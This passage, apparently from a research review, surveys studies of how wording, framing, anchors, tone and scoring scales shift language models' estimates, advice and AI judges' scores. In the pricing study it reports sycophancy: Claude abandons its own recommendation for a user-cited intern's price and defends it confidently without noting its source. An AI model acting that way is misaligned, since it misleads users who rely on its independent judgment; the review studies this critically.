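Researchers often add instructions of this kind for convenience. Crane and colleagues at first received many ranges and many replies without an answer, so they told the model always to answer and to give a single figure. They report no comparison of the figures with and without that instruction. One would be useful here, because a ban on ranges is one of the most common forms of "just give me a number".

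The answer format can also affect the numbers a model gives. In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-14B, predict how individual people over 50 would answer a European survey. In two of the questions, respondents estimated their chances of reaching a certain age and of working full-time after 63. The model's predictions formed a fairly smooth distribution when it could give any number from 0 to 100, but bunched around a few values when it had to choose a multiple of 10.

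Garzón and colleagues present this result in graphs and don't state how far the average moved. The two prompts also described the scale differently, so the fixed steps may not be the only cause. Rounding to the nearest ten changes an answer by at most five points, and most of these changes should cancel out in an average. A larger or one-sided shift would suggest that the model was picking a familiar number such as 50% or 80% instead of rounding an estimate.

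### From "slightly" to "drastically"

Some wording is meant to change the amount in an answer, since a manager who asks for drastically more wants a larger increase than one who asks for slightly more. *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?* (Tabach, 2026) tested how Claude Haiku 4.5 turns such words into amounts. The model set the share of working time that architects spent on each of three tasks. In some prompts, Tabach told the model that the architects should spend more time on innovation, and described the increase with a word such as "slightly" or "drastically". In others, he also gave the current share. He ran each prompt 30 times at temperature zero and 30 times at 0.7, for a total of 6,620 runs including a few controls.

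When the prompt didn't give the current share, the ten words produced only five different medians at temperature zero. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" gave 50% in every run. "Moderately" gave 45%, perhaps because the model treated it as advice to keep the share moderate. The five stronger words gave between 60% and 70%, with "dramatically" and "drastically" both at 70%. Every prompt for "more time" included an intensity word, so 50% may be the model's default for any increase rather than a response to "slightly".

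The words mattered less when the prompt gave the current share, unless that share was low:

| Current share | Gap between the medians for weaker and stronger words |
|---|---|
| 0% or 5% | about 40 points |
| 50% | 5 points |
| 75% | none (every word gave 80%) |

Tabach also measured how much of the variation in the ranking of the answers each factor explained. Over all ten starting values, the current share explained 78% and the word 8%, in separate tests. When the current share was 25% or less, however, the word explained more (65.3%) than the share (12.5%). For current shares between 32% and 75%, the word explained 6.5% and the share 88.0%.

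This is partly because an increase from 75% has to end above 75%, so the current share would explain much of the variation even if each word always added the same amount. The shrinking gap between words is better evidence that the model relied less on the words. At 50% there was plenty of room for a drastic increase, but stronger words raised the share only five points more than weaker ones did.

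At 89%, whether the model changed the share at all depended on the word. With "moderately" and the four weakest words, it always made a small increase. With "considerably", "substantially" and "significantly", it never changed the share in the 30 runs at temperature zero, and typically explained that the shares had to add up to 100%. "Dramatically" led to a change in only one run, but "drastically" did so in 28, with a median of about 91%. Tabach suggests that the model interpreted "drastically" as "as much as possible", a request it could still satisfy. At the higher temperature, the answers varied more but the main patterns remained.

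The experiment tested one small model on one task, without a comparison to people, who may not distinguish "slightly" from "somewhat" either. The words are part of the request, so these shifts aren't a bias. They suggest that wording influences an amount more when the model has no figure to start from. If the same is true of style cues, "no caveats" would have its largest effect on open questions such as "how long will my kitchen take?" and a smaller effect when the user mentions a builder's quote.

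### Suggested prices and news articles

Like other source cues, a colleague's suggestion or a news article can contain evidence, so a model may have good reason to change its estimate in response. In *Confirmation Bias in LLM Pricing Recommendations*, Cohen and Hage-Youssef used 350,000 price recommendations from Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini to examine whether models change their estimates by more than the evidence justifies. Both researchers are at McGill University, and the consultancy CRA hosts the paper.

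The models had to set the launch price of a premium T-shirt that cost $12 to make. The prompt described the target profit margin and the prices of competing products. Without a suggested price, Claude recommended about $64 on average and GPT about $57. The researchers then added one sentence to the prompt, such as "An intern on the team suggested $78 to be the right price." They varied the suggested price and attributed it to one of seven sources, including a manager, another language model and the consulting firm McKinsey.

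Claude usually gave more weight to sources with more authority. A suggestion of $52 lowered its average price by $2.66 when it came from an intern and by $7.92 when it came from McKinsey. That is sensible if McKinsey knows more about pricing than an intern. GPT was less consistent. A suggestion of $70 raised its price by about $11 whatever the source, while a suggestion of $90 raised it by $13 when the source was an intern and by $21 when it was McKinsey.

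Absurd suggestions are more revealing because they contain almost no evidence about a sensible price. A suggestion of $1,000 raised Claude's average price by only about $0.50, but GPT's by $5.55. But a suggestion of $160, also well above the product's intended range, raised Claude's average by $5.20.

The suggestion had a much stronger effect when it came after Claude had already recommended a price. The user replied, "Are you sure that this is the right selling price?" and added the same sentence about the suggested price and its source. The table shows how often Claude recommended exactly the suggested price.

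| Suggested price | Suggestion in the first message | Suggestion after a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| $30 | 2.9% | 83.5% |
| $52 | 23.2% | 99.6% |
| $78 | 14.8% | 97.5% |
| $100 | 0.1% | 63.6% |
| $160 | 0.0% | 12.6% |

The sentence about the price was the same in both cases, so its information about T-shirts can't explain the difference. A user who objects may have a good reason to reject the first price, but that would hardly justify near-total agreement with an intern's figure. In one conversation, Claude first recommended $48 and called it a competitive price for a premium T-shirt. After a challenge that cited an intern's suggestion of $160, it adopted that price and argued confidently that the shirt belonged in the luxury range. The second answer gave no sign that the price came from the user.

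When challenged up to four more times, Claude adopted the $160 price in 83.4% of conversations, but adopted a $10 price, which was below the cost of making the shirt, in only 13.0%. GPT never adopted either price. It was also less likely than Claude to adopt the more plausible prices exactly, though it often settled close to them when the suggestion was in the first message.

Cohen and Hage-Youssef write that "Are you sure?" is often enough to overturn Claude's recommendation, but their challenges always included a suggested price, so they didn't test the effect of doubt alone. They also didn't test bluntness alone, since no condition asked for a firm price without suggesting one.

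News articles are harder to assess because they mix facts with framing. Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, collected about 93,000 forecasts from language models for 111 prediction markets on the war in Ukraine. People in these markets bet on future events, and the price serves as an estimate of an event's probability. Sixty-five of the markets were about territory, such as whether one side would control a certain city by a given date. For each forecast, the model received basic information about the market and its prices, either alone or together with English-language news, a price chart, a war map and traders' comments.

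The extra material raised the forecast probability of Russian territorial gains by 2.4 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1.4 for GPT-5-mini and 0.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the shift for Gemini 2.5 Flash could be due to chance. When the material raised a forecast, the increase was wrong 64% to 72% of the time, judged by the later market price. The researchers also tested a model whose training data already covered the outcomes, and its increases were wrong about as often. They conclude that the distortion came mainly from the sources and not from the models' lack of information about the outcomes.

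That conclusion leaves open whether the wording of the articles caused the bias. Articles about Russian advances report events in a certain tone, and a model should respond to the events. The choice of facts may matter more than the tone. When Khandoga and colleagues added Ukrainian military sources, the bias fell in all three models that didn't know the outcomes, but those sources brought new facts as well as a different perspective. To isolate the effect of framing, an evaluator would have to rewrite an article in several tones, keep every fact and figure, and give the model only one version at a time.

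## Experiments with equivalent wordings and irrelevant numbers

A colleague's suggested price or a news article can contain evidence, so a model that changes its answer in response may be reasoning well. Equivalent wordings and irrelevant numbers mostly add no evidence. A treatment that works for 60% of patients fails for the other 40%, and the number on a roulette wheel has no bearing on how long a kitchen renovation takes. Because the relevant facts are the same in both prompts, a consistent model should give the same answer, and an evaluator can detect a bias without knowing the right answer. These experiments are therefore the cleanest tests of whether wording alone can change an answer. However, they don't test requests to drop caveats, and some of the paired prompts are less equivalent than they look.

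### Gains and losses

Zhang and colleagues wrote 240 scenarios about health, money, education or careers, and legal or consumer disputes. In one, the user is considering investing $8,000 of $20,000 in savings in a friend's startup. The gain wording gives a 60% chance that the investment will lead to a positive outcome, and the loss wording gives a 40% chance that it will not. They tested each scenario at success rates of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, recommended "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and rated the risk and their own confidence from 1 to 5.

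The recommendation differed between the two wordings in 32.4% of cases, but it flipped between yes and no in only 0.63%. All the other changes were to or from "uncertain". In 62% of these, the model answered "uncertain" under the gain wording and no under the loss wording. In another 32%, a yes became "uncertain". The wording therefore mostly affected whether the model gave a definite answer.

The size of the effect depended on the odds. The table shows how much higher the average ratings were under the loss wording, in points on the five-point scales.

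| Chance of success | Risk rating | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.54 | +0.79 |
| 40% | +0.29 | +0.56 |
| 60% | +0.21 | +0.19 |
| 80% | +0.11 | −0.14 |

When the chance of success is 20%, the loss wording puts the larger number, 80%, next to the bad outcome. That may be why the models then answered "no" more often and with more confidence. Three people compared 140 pairs of replies without knowing which wording had produced them. They found that replies to the loss wording made the action seem riskier, but they noticed no significant difference in how certain the replies sounded, so a model's confidence rating can change without an obvious change in tone.

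Ordinary variation between runs explains only a small part of the result. In a follow-up with three models and more conversational prompts, two runs of the same wording gave different recommendations 7.1% of the time, compared with 34.3% for opposite wordings. One older model, GPT-4o-mini, raised the overall average by changing its recommendation in 63% of cases. The other six models changed theirs in 22% to 33% of cases, with GPT-5 at the top of that range.

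These models could always answer "uncertain". A user who forbids maybes removes that option, so the wording might then push more answers to a plain yes or no. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this, but tasks with only two options do show large effects. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) had models choose between a safe option and a gamble, with the outcomes worded as lives saved or lives lost. Before choosing, the models could open as many as four of seven cards with more information. This narrowed the gap in choices between the two wordings in most models, but the gap clearly fell within ten percentage points in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and card limit. Two models kept gaps of 28 to 66 points. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) found that a logically equivalent change to the prompt raised the share of answers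 choosing one option from 4.3% to 68.8%. That study used a fixed pair of wordings, so its result shows how large an effect can get rather than the usual size.

Another drawback of problems about lives saved and lost is that they appear in models' training data. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) tested how this affects gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. When the prompt didn't name the psychological effect, the model chose the sure option almost every time under both wordings. When the prompt named the effect, it chose the sure option 99.4% of the time under the gain wording and 37.5% under the loss wording. The gap was even larger on invented scenarios unrelated to medicine, so the model wasn't just repeating the textbook figures. It may have been acting out a human pattern from its training data. Questions about everyday advice, such as whether to back a friend's startup,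 are less likely to trigger this kind of recognition.

### "More", "less" and questions that name an answer

Unlike requests for advice, arithmetic problems have answers that can be checked. Shafiei and colleagues wrote 300 problems comparing two people's totals, such as the hours each spends cleaning in a week. In that example, one person cleans for eight hours on Monday, half as long on Wednesday and twice as long on Saturday. The model had to say whether the second person's total was more than, less than or equal to the first person's. Without changing the totals, the prompts varied in wording: some were neutral, some asked directly about "more", "less" or "equal", and some added a remark such as "Person A often spends more".

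The researchers counted errors by direction. "More" was the wrong answer to 213 of the 300 questions, so a model that wrongly said "more" to 43 of them had an error rate of 20% in that direction. When the six models had to reply in one word, their errors usually shifted towards the cue word in the prompt. Wrong answers of "equal" were rare under the neutral prompt but reached 94% in one case when the prompt mentioned equality. The models also showed bias under the neutral prompt, wrongly saying "more" to between 26% and 93% of the questions where that answer was wrong, depending on the model.

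Claude Sonnet 3.7 didn't fit the pattern. With the cue at the end of the prompt, it wrongly said "more" 46% of the time under the neutral wording, 20% when the question asked about "more" and 58% after a remark containing "less". The model may have followed the remark's meaning instead of repeating its wording. The remark described Person A, while the answer had to describe Person B, and if Person A often spends less, then Person B presumably spends more. Even so, the model should have based its answer on the sums.

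Some of the errors also came from how the models reported their results. When they wrote out their reasoning in a fixed format, they often calculated correctly but then phrased the result in the cue's terms, for example "Person A spends less" where the scoring expected "more" for Person B. Free-form written reasoning reduced errors a good deal, bringing most error rates below 30%. A prompt that demands a bare answer excludes this reasoning, which is a reason to expect cues of this kind to cause more errors in one-word replies.

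Irrelevant descriptions of people could also change the model's answers. When the direct question about "more" came first, Claude Sonnet 3.7 wrongly said "more" 20% of the time with neutral placeholders and 29% to 46% of the time when the second person was described as, for example, "a woman" or "an Asian person". But under the neutral prompt, some of these descriptions lowered the error rate.

A question can also name one of the possible answers. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models on short cases from law, finance and medicine. The neutral version of each question asked which of several categories or diagnoses was right, and other versions named one, as in "Is this a courts question?" The table shows accuracy on multiple-choice items when the question named an option without giving a reason for it.

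| Model | Names the right option | Names a wrong option | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 87.9% | 27.5% | 60 |
| Mistral 24B | 73.7% | 54.5% | 19 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 89.5% | 29.3% | 60 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 81.6% | 47.7% | 34 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4% | 34.3% | 50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 67.3% | 61.0% | 6 |

The small models look best in the first column, but only because they agreed with the question and it named the correct option. The largest Llama model's accuracy was similar in both columns, so the option named in the question had little effect on it. A supporting reason that pointed to a wrong option lowered accuracy much less than a question that named one. When the question was neutral and only the reason pointed to a wrong option, accuracy was between 67% and 85%.

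No model in the study answered every yes-or-no version of any case correctly. This is the study's most dramatic result, but it is less alarming given that each case had more than 50 versions, because a model that is right 60% of the time would almost never answer all of them correctly. Some of the labels are also debatable. For example, the benchmark labels a small-claims suit against a chain store as a courts question but not a consumer question. A model that answers yes to both is marked wrong on the second, even though that answer is not obviously incorrect.

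### Patients' questions

Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *This Treatment Works, Right?*, tested whether phrasing a question with hope or fear changes what a model concludes from medical evidence. From each of 368 systematic reviews, they wrote positive and negative questions, such as "How effective is X for Y?" and "How ineffective is X for Y?" Eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, answered both versions using the same summaries of clinical trials. An AI judge decided whether each answer reported a higher, lower, similar or uncertain outcome with the treatment.

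Two answers to the same positive question agreed 76.2% of the time, compared with 72.0% for answers to a positive and a negative question. This framing effect of about four percentage points was statistically clear but small. Nearly a quarter of the pairs disagreed even when the question was identical. Some disagreements were pairs in which one answer was uncertain, so not all were contradictions.

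The gap was wider in conversations of four turns, where agreement was 78.4% for repeated positive questions and 70.7% for opposite ones. For most models, the gap grew as the conversation went on. But the later turns were no longer equivalent, because the user said in the positive version that a friend had done well on the treatment and that many online reviews were good, and said the reverse in the negative version. Anecdotes are poor evidence compared with clinical trials, so they should hardly change a model's answer, but this part of the test measured sycophancy as well as framing.

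Some of the single questions weren't true opposites either. For example, studies may show both that a treatment is good and that it is harmful. The result doesn't depend on such pairs, because the plain question about effectiveness had the largest framing effect. Yun and colleagues also expected framing to sway models more when questions used plain language instead of technical terms, but they found no difference, perhaps because the models were given the same trial summaries either way. A chatbot that searches for its own evidence might find different studies for "does it work?" and "does it not work?", which could widen the gap between its answers.

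### Do models move more than people?

The best-matched comparison of people and models is *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts* (Lior, Nacchace and Stanovsky, 2025), which took 1,000 real texts with a clear sentiment, recast each in a positive or negative light, and tested how people and eleven models judged the sentiment. All the models responded broadly as people did, with correlations of at least 0.52, though GPT models were the least similar. Both people and models changed their judgments more after positive reframing than after negative reframing.

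These correlations show that models tended to react to the same texts as people did, but they don't measure who reacted more strongly. A shift in perceived sentiment isn't necessarily a mistake, because sentiment depends partly on how favorably a text presents its facts.

When researchers compared the size of the shift in models and people, the models' answers shifted more. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), people rated a medicine's effectiveness at 5.2 out of 7 after a positive description and 4.6 after a negative one. GPT-3.5 rated it 5 in all eleven positive trials and 4 in all eleven negative ones. Its one-point shift was larger than people's, but it was also the smallest possible for a model that answers in whole numbers. The difference was much bigger for moral dilemmas. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany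 and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cheung and colleagues found a 45% shift in models' responses, compared with 5% in people's.

These comparisons are too few to support a general rule, and the size of a model's shift can depend heavily on the prompt. On the same problem, gpt-oss-120B's gap was near zero when the prompt didn't name the effect and about 60 points when it did.

### How wording affects AI judges

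Many studies of framing cues rely on AI judges, so a judge that reacts to the wording of its own instructions can distort the results for every model it grades. In *When Wording Steers the Evaluation*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 14 judges opposite questions about the same item, such as whether a text was toxic and whether it was non-toxic. A judge contradicted itself if it gave the same answer to both. The judges also checked facts and grammar, and assessed whether a reply gave real help with a forbidden goal.

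Contradiction rates averaged 5.7% for GPT-5-mini, 5.8% for GPT-5 and 7% to 8% for the largest Llama and Qwen models. The smallest Llama model contradicted itself 66% of the time. Random answers would produce a rate of only 50%, so the model must often have given the same answer to both questions, as it would if it overlooked the "non". Larger models weren't always more consistent. One mid-sized Qwen model contradicted itself on 71% of the toxicity items, while a smaller one did so on only 6%.

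The Llama judges leaned towards yes and the OpenAI judges towards no. Hwang and colleagues take this as a sign of lasting differences between model families, but these judges differed from the average by no more than about 2.5 percentage points. The contradictions matter more, and researchers would miss them if they asked only "Is this answer overconfident?" and never "Is this answer suitably cautious?"

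Changing the scoring scale alone can change a model's scores. In *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini grade the same replies on 13 scales, then converted all the scores to a range of 0 to 100. Compared with scores given on a 0 to 5 scale, 14.2% differed by more than ten points and 5.7% by more than twenty. Scores were more sensitive to the scale on tasks that called for a judgement of quality than on tasks with a checkable answer. If GPT-5-mini used whole numbers on the 0 to 5 scale, rounding could explain shifts of up to ten points, but not larger ones.

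Scales with unusual upper limits changed the scores most. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, 81.5% of scores were, after conversion, more than ten points away from those on a scale from 0 to 100. The judge's most common score there was 7.0, which it gave in 58.5% of cases and which converts to 80 out of 100. On the scale from 0 to 5, it gave the maximum in 78.9% of cases. The judge probably chose 7.0 because it is a familiar round number, so the scale seems to have changed the score it reported and not its underlying assessment of the replies.

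Switching between ordinary scales also changed some scores. When the judge used a 0–10 scale instead of a 0–5 scale, 4.8% of scores for maths answers and 20% of scores for following instructions moved by more than ten points. Some of this is presumably run-to-run variation. The effect also varied widely between judges. On science and maths questions, switching from a 0–5 scale to a 0.74–1.48 scale moved 5.3% of scores by more than ten points for Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 99.1% for Llama-3.1-8B.

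A judge's prompt may also contain a number that the judge should ignore. Companies often have a model revise a text until a judge accepts it, and the earlier score can remain in the prompt. Kapetanovic and colleagues simulated this with 20 fixed texts, eight judges, a scale from 0 to 5 and a pass mark of 4. Some prompts described the text as a revision and gave an earlier score. The researchers had picked this score at random from below the pass mark, so it contained no information about the text.

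Seven of the eight judges gave lower average scores when the prompt included an earlier score. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's average fell by 0.71 points, and the share of texts it passed fell by 22 percentage points. For GPT-4.1, the drops were 0.41 points and 14 percentage points. Llama-3.3-70B's average fell by only 0.03 points. The earlier scores were random, but the judges weren't told that. A reviewer who hears that a colleague failed a text has some reason to look at it more critically, so the score was relevant given the information the judges had.

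In one closer test, GPT-4.1 gave a piece of creative writing 5.00 on average with no earlier score and about 4.36 with one, and it made almost no difference whether that score was 1.0 or 3.9. The model seems to have reacted more to being told of a rejection than to the number itself. But when it rated a summary, its rating rose by about 0.27 for every extra point in the earlier score, which is much closer to ordinary anchoring.

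The researchers also tested GPT-4.1 on 441 business messages that people had checked against company rules. Of the messages that an older system had misclassified, the model classified 21.6% correctly when it saw no earlier label and 11.3% when it saw the wrong one. On messages that the older system had classified correctly, a made-up wrong label also lowered the model's accuracy, from 76.3% to 68.5%.

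### Measuring the pull of an anchor

Researchers measure how strongly anchors affect estimates with the anchoring index:

anchoring index = (estimate with high anchor − estimate with low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

Suppose a homeowner mentions living at number 4, and the model estimates seven weeks for the kitchen. For a homeowner with the same kitchen at number 24, it estimates eleven weeks. The estimates differ by 4 and the anchors by 20, so the index is 0.2. An index of 0 means that the anchor had no effect on the estimate, and an index of 1 means that the estimate changed by as much as the anchor.

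*Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) uses a version based on logarithms, which suits quantities that can differ by large factors:

log index = ln(high estimate / low estimate) / ln(high anchor / low anchor)

For the two kitchens, the index is ln(11/7) / ln(24/4), or about 0.25. Because a number in a prompt might be evidence, the study presents the same number once as the output of an unrelated random-number generator and once as a figure from a reliable reference source. A good estimator should have an index near 0 in the first case and a higher one in the second. The difference between the two shows whether a model gives more weight to a useful number than to a useless one, which a single index can't show.

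In a classic 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and then asked people what percentage of African countries were in the United Nations. People who saw the wheel stop at 10 guessed 25%, and those who saw it stop at 65 guessed 45%, which gives an index of 20/55, or 0.36. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) put the same question to six small and mostly old models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2-7B, along with variants that used other groups of countries and other pairs of numbers. The study measured the probability each model assigned to every answer from 0% to 100%, so it could detect a shift even if the most likely answer stayed the same. The average answer usually rose with the number on the wheel, but the size of the increase varied widely between models. Valencia-Clavijo left the original question out of the overall results because the experiment might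 have been described in the models' training data.

Stronger models show the anchoring effect too. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) tested models ranging from tiny ones to GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 and found that most were at least as susceptible as people, who typically have an anchoring index of 0.4 to 0.6.

*Prompt Framing Distorts Count Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection* (2026) studied the same question with a practical task, counting the errors in a passage. When the prompt gave a number that was too low, the counts of all six models changed significantly. GPT-5.4 and two Claude models followed the number closely. The counts of two Gemini models barely changed, but they were too low whatever the prompt said. A low index can therefore mean either that a model knows the answer well or that it responds little to its input.

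### Whether larger or reasoning models resist

Researchers disagree about whether this problem lessens as models improve. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* found that larger models were less anchored than small ones and that reasoning models did best. Results for equivalent wordings are often similar. Within the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families, larger models showed a smaller gap between questions that named right options and questions that named wrong ones. The most capable AI judges were among the least affected by opposite phrasings and odd scales. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* reports that in 2026 Ge and colleagues found reasoning models largely insensitive to gain and loss wording.

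*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) came to the opposite conclusion about anchors. It tested seven models, some of which reason before they answer, on several biases known from psychology. Anchoring was the only one that moved the models in the same direction as people. The study found no sign that more reasoning reduced it, but with only five anchoring questions it could have missed a modest reduction. Among the judges that saw earlier scores, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 shifted further than any of the small open models, and Llama models showed no steady trend with size. GPT-5.4 reacted most strongly to a misleading count of errors. GPT-5 changed its advice between gain and loss wording more often than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

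Part of the disagreement may come from the kind of number in the prompt. A number from a roulette wheel is clearly not evidence about the United Nations, and a more capable model is more likely to notice this. An earlier score or a count of errors looks like information, and a more capable model may also be better at taking it into account. More capable models would then anchor less on clearly irrelevant numbers, but just as much, or even more, on numbers that look informative. No study has tested this directly, but researchers could do so by running the design with a random-number generator and a reference source on models of different sizes.

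How much a model has learned about a subject also affects how far an anchor changes its answer. According to *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026), Owusu and Feldman (2026) found that models could resist an anchor when their confidence was high, even if they were wrong, and gave way when it was low, even if they were accurate. Larger models have learned more facts, so a test built on facts will make them look resistant. A test on questions that nobody can look up, such as how long a particular kitchen job will take, may not have this effect.

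The design of the test can also determine the result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) ran nine models through 2,430 versions of an anchoring experiment, which varied the system prompt, the distance of the anchor, the way the prompt introduced it, the question and the treatment of extreme answers. Researchers could reasonably make each of these choices differently, and their choices can change the conclusion about whether models anchor at all. A single index from one set of questions is therefore weak evidence that a model resists anchoring.

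## Effects of tone and prompting style on accuracy

Researchers can tell whether a cue makes a model more or less accurate if they know the answer to a question or will learn it later. Most such tests of tone have compared polite prompts with rude ones, which is different from testing a request to be blunt or to drop caveats.

### The dispute over rudeness

Yin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Should We Respect LLMs?*, wrote prompts at eight levels of politeness in English, Chinese and Japanese. The rudest prompts, which included an insult, made GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B less accurate. GPT-4 scored 76.5% with the rudest prompt, 75.8% with the politest, and 79.1%, its best score, with a plain instruction near the middle of the scale. The prompts also differed in the strength of their instructions, since the politest one told the model it didn't need to do something that the plain one told it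 not to do.

Dobariya and Kumar (2025), in *Mind Your Tone*, reported that GPT-4o answered more accurately when prompts were ruder. They gave it 50 multiple-choice questions on maths, science and history, and told it to reply with only a letter. One very polite prompt began "Would you be so kind as to solve the following question?" and a very rude one began "You poor creature, do you even know how to solve this?" Over ten runs, average accuracy rose steadily with rudeness, from 80.8% for very polite prompts to 82.2% for neutral and 84.8% for very rude ones.

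In one test of 50 questions, GPT-4o answered an average of 40.4 correctly when addressed very politely and 42.4 when addressed very rudely, a gap of two questions, or four percentage points. The difference looked highly statistically significant because the statistical test compared the ten runs, and the score hardly varied from run to run. But every run used the same 50 questions, so the result shows that the gap is stable on those questions, not that rudeness would help on others. If the results on exactly two questions had changed, both in favour of rudeness, that would be no more surprising than two coin tosses landing on the same side. ChatGPT's research tool also wrote the questions and supplied the answer key, so two errors in the key could account for the whole gap.

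The gap between very polite and very rude prompts almost disappeared when Dobariya and Kumar repeated the test in February 2026. Their longer paper, also titled *Mind Your Tone* (2026), reports accuracy of 82.2% for very polite prompts, 80.4% for neutral and 82.6% for very rude. Very polite prompts did significantly better than neutral ones this time, after doing significantly worse in the first test. Perhaps OpenAI had updated the model in between. Significance tests that compared runs from a single session were poor predictors of the next session's results.

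*Does Tone Change the Answer?* (Cai, Shen and colleagues, December 2025) tested GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout on 1,446 questions from six subjects. It ran each prompt ten times, averaged the runs for each question, and then compared tones question by question. Very rude prompts did worse than neutral or very polite ones in 27 of 36 comparisons, usually by a small margin. Of the 54 comparisons between tones, four were statistically significant, and about three would be expected by chance. The largest of the four was on philosophy questions, where Llama scored 3.2 points lower with very rude prompts than with neutral ones.

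When Cai and colleagues pooled the subjects into sciences and humanities, 3 of 18 comparisons were significant and no difference exceeded two points. They conclude that tone matters little in mixed use. The effects do seem small, but one is probably real. Llama scored 1.9 points lower on the humanities questions when the prompt was very rude instead of neutral, and this difference (interval 0.7 to 3.1) remains significant after a strict correction for all 18 comparisons. In every model, the pooled results also rule out an advantage of more than about 1.2 points for very rude over very polite prompts.

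The longer paper by Dobariya and Kumar, published in May 2026, again found that tone could affect accuracy. Besides the 50 questions, it used 570 from MMLU, a general-knowledge test, and added flattery and threats such as "If you don't get this question right, I will destroy you." Accuracy varied across the seven tones by only 1.3 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.0 for GPT-4o, but by 11.1 for GPT-5-nano and 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. GPT-5-nano scored lowest on prompts with threats, and Flash Lite scored lowest on prompts with flattery.

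Those two large gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. Flash Lite gave the same answers in every run, so the researchers compared its results across questions instead of runs. Flattery, threats and very rude prompts all still did significantly worse than the neutral prompt. For GPT-5-nano they compared only runs, but the 11 points it lost under threats amount to more than 60 questions. Even if three answers in ten had changed, the standard error across questions would be only about 2.2 points. However, the neutral prompt had no added text, while the flattery and threats ran to several sentences, so some of the loss could come from the extra text rather than its tone.

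*Understanding Tone-Dependent Inference Cost in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Dobariya, 2026), a follow-up from July 2026, dealt with that problem. It used the same 570 questions and four models, with new opening lines of similar length for all seven tones and an added instruction to reason step by step. The gap between the best and worst tones shrank to 0.8 points for GPT-5-nano and 3.0 for Flash Lite. Written reasoning may have made the models less sensitive to tone, but the new opening lines were also milder, so the comparison can't show which change narrowed the gap.

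All four of these recent studies ran each prompt ten times, but they differed in other ways:

| Study | Questions | Models | What the tests compared | Largest gap between tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 50 | 1 | Runs | 4.0 points |
| December 2025 | 1,446 | 3 | Questions | Up to 1.9 points after pooling |
| May 2026 (MMLU) | 570 | 4 | Runs for three models, questions for one | 1.3 to 12.5 points, depending on the model |
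| July 2026 | 570 | 4 | Runs | 0.8 to 3.0 points, depending on the model |

The larger studies show no general benefit from rudeness, and ordinary politeness usually changes accuracy by a few points at most. Large losses appeared in only one study, where small models were prompted with threats and flattery.

The July study also comes closest to testing a request to leave things out. Its rude prompt began "Do not waste my time or give any extra text." Compared with the neutral prompt, it shortened GPT-4o's answers by 17% and raised accuracy by 1.2 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers also became shorter, but its accuracy fell by 2.5 points. Flash Lite's answers became 35% longer, and its accuracy fell by 3.0 points. The neutral prompt also limited length, by calling for a single letter, and the rude one combined impatience with a request for brevity. Even so, the results suggest that such a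 request doesn't affect all models the same way.

*No Universal Courtesy* (Mehta, Saxena and Chhikara, 2026) also found that the effects of politeness differed between models and languages. The study rated 22,500 replies on qualities such as clarity and depth, but not on correctness.

### Prompts for forecasting

Users who ask for an estimate often want a probability, which multiple-choice tests don't measure. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 short prompts on 100 yes-or-no questions, such as whether the company X would declare bankruptcy in 2024. The outcomes all became known after the models' training data ended. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B answered each question with each prompt. The neutral prompt asked only for a probability in a fixed format, and most of the others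 added an instruction to it.

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better. In their main analysis, none of the 37 other prompts made forecasts reliably more accurate, and two made them clearly worse. "Bayesian Reasoning" told the model to start from a prior probability and update it with each piece of information. "Propose-Evaluate-Select" told it to generate five candidate answers, weigh them and choose the best. The table shows these two prompts and some of the others.

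| Prompt | Average distance from 50% (points) | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 13.4 | n/a |
| Be cautious of overconfidence | 13.7 | 0.000 |
| "You are a highly accurate superforecaster" | 17.1 | −0.001 |
| A tip that rewards forecasts near 0% or 100% | 16.0 | +0.006 |
| Reason step by step | 17.2 | −0.011 |
| Bayesian Reasoning | 19.9 | +0.030 |
| Propose-Evaluate-Select | 17.5 | +0.033 |

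An increase of 0.03 matters here because the models' scores averaged about 0.22, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. The two bad prompts therefore removed most or all of the models' advantage over that forecaster.

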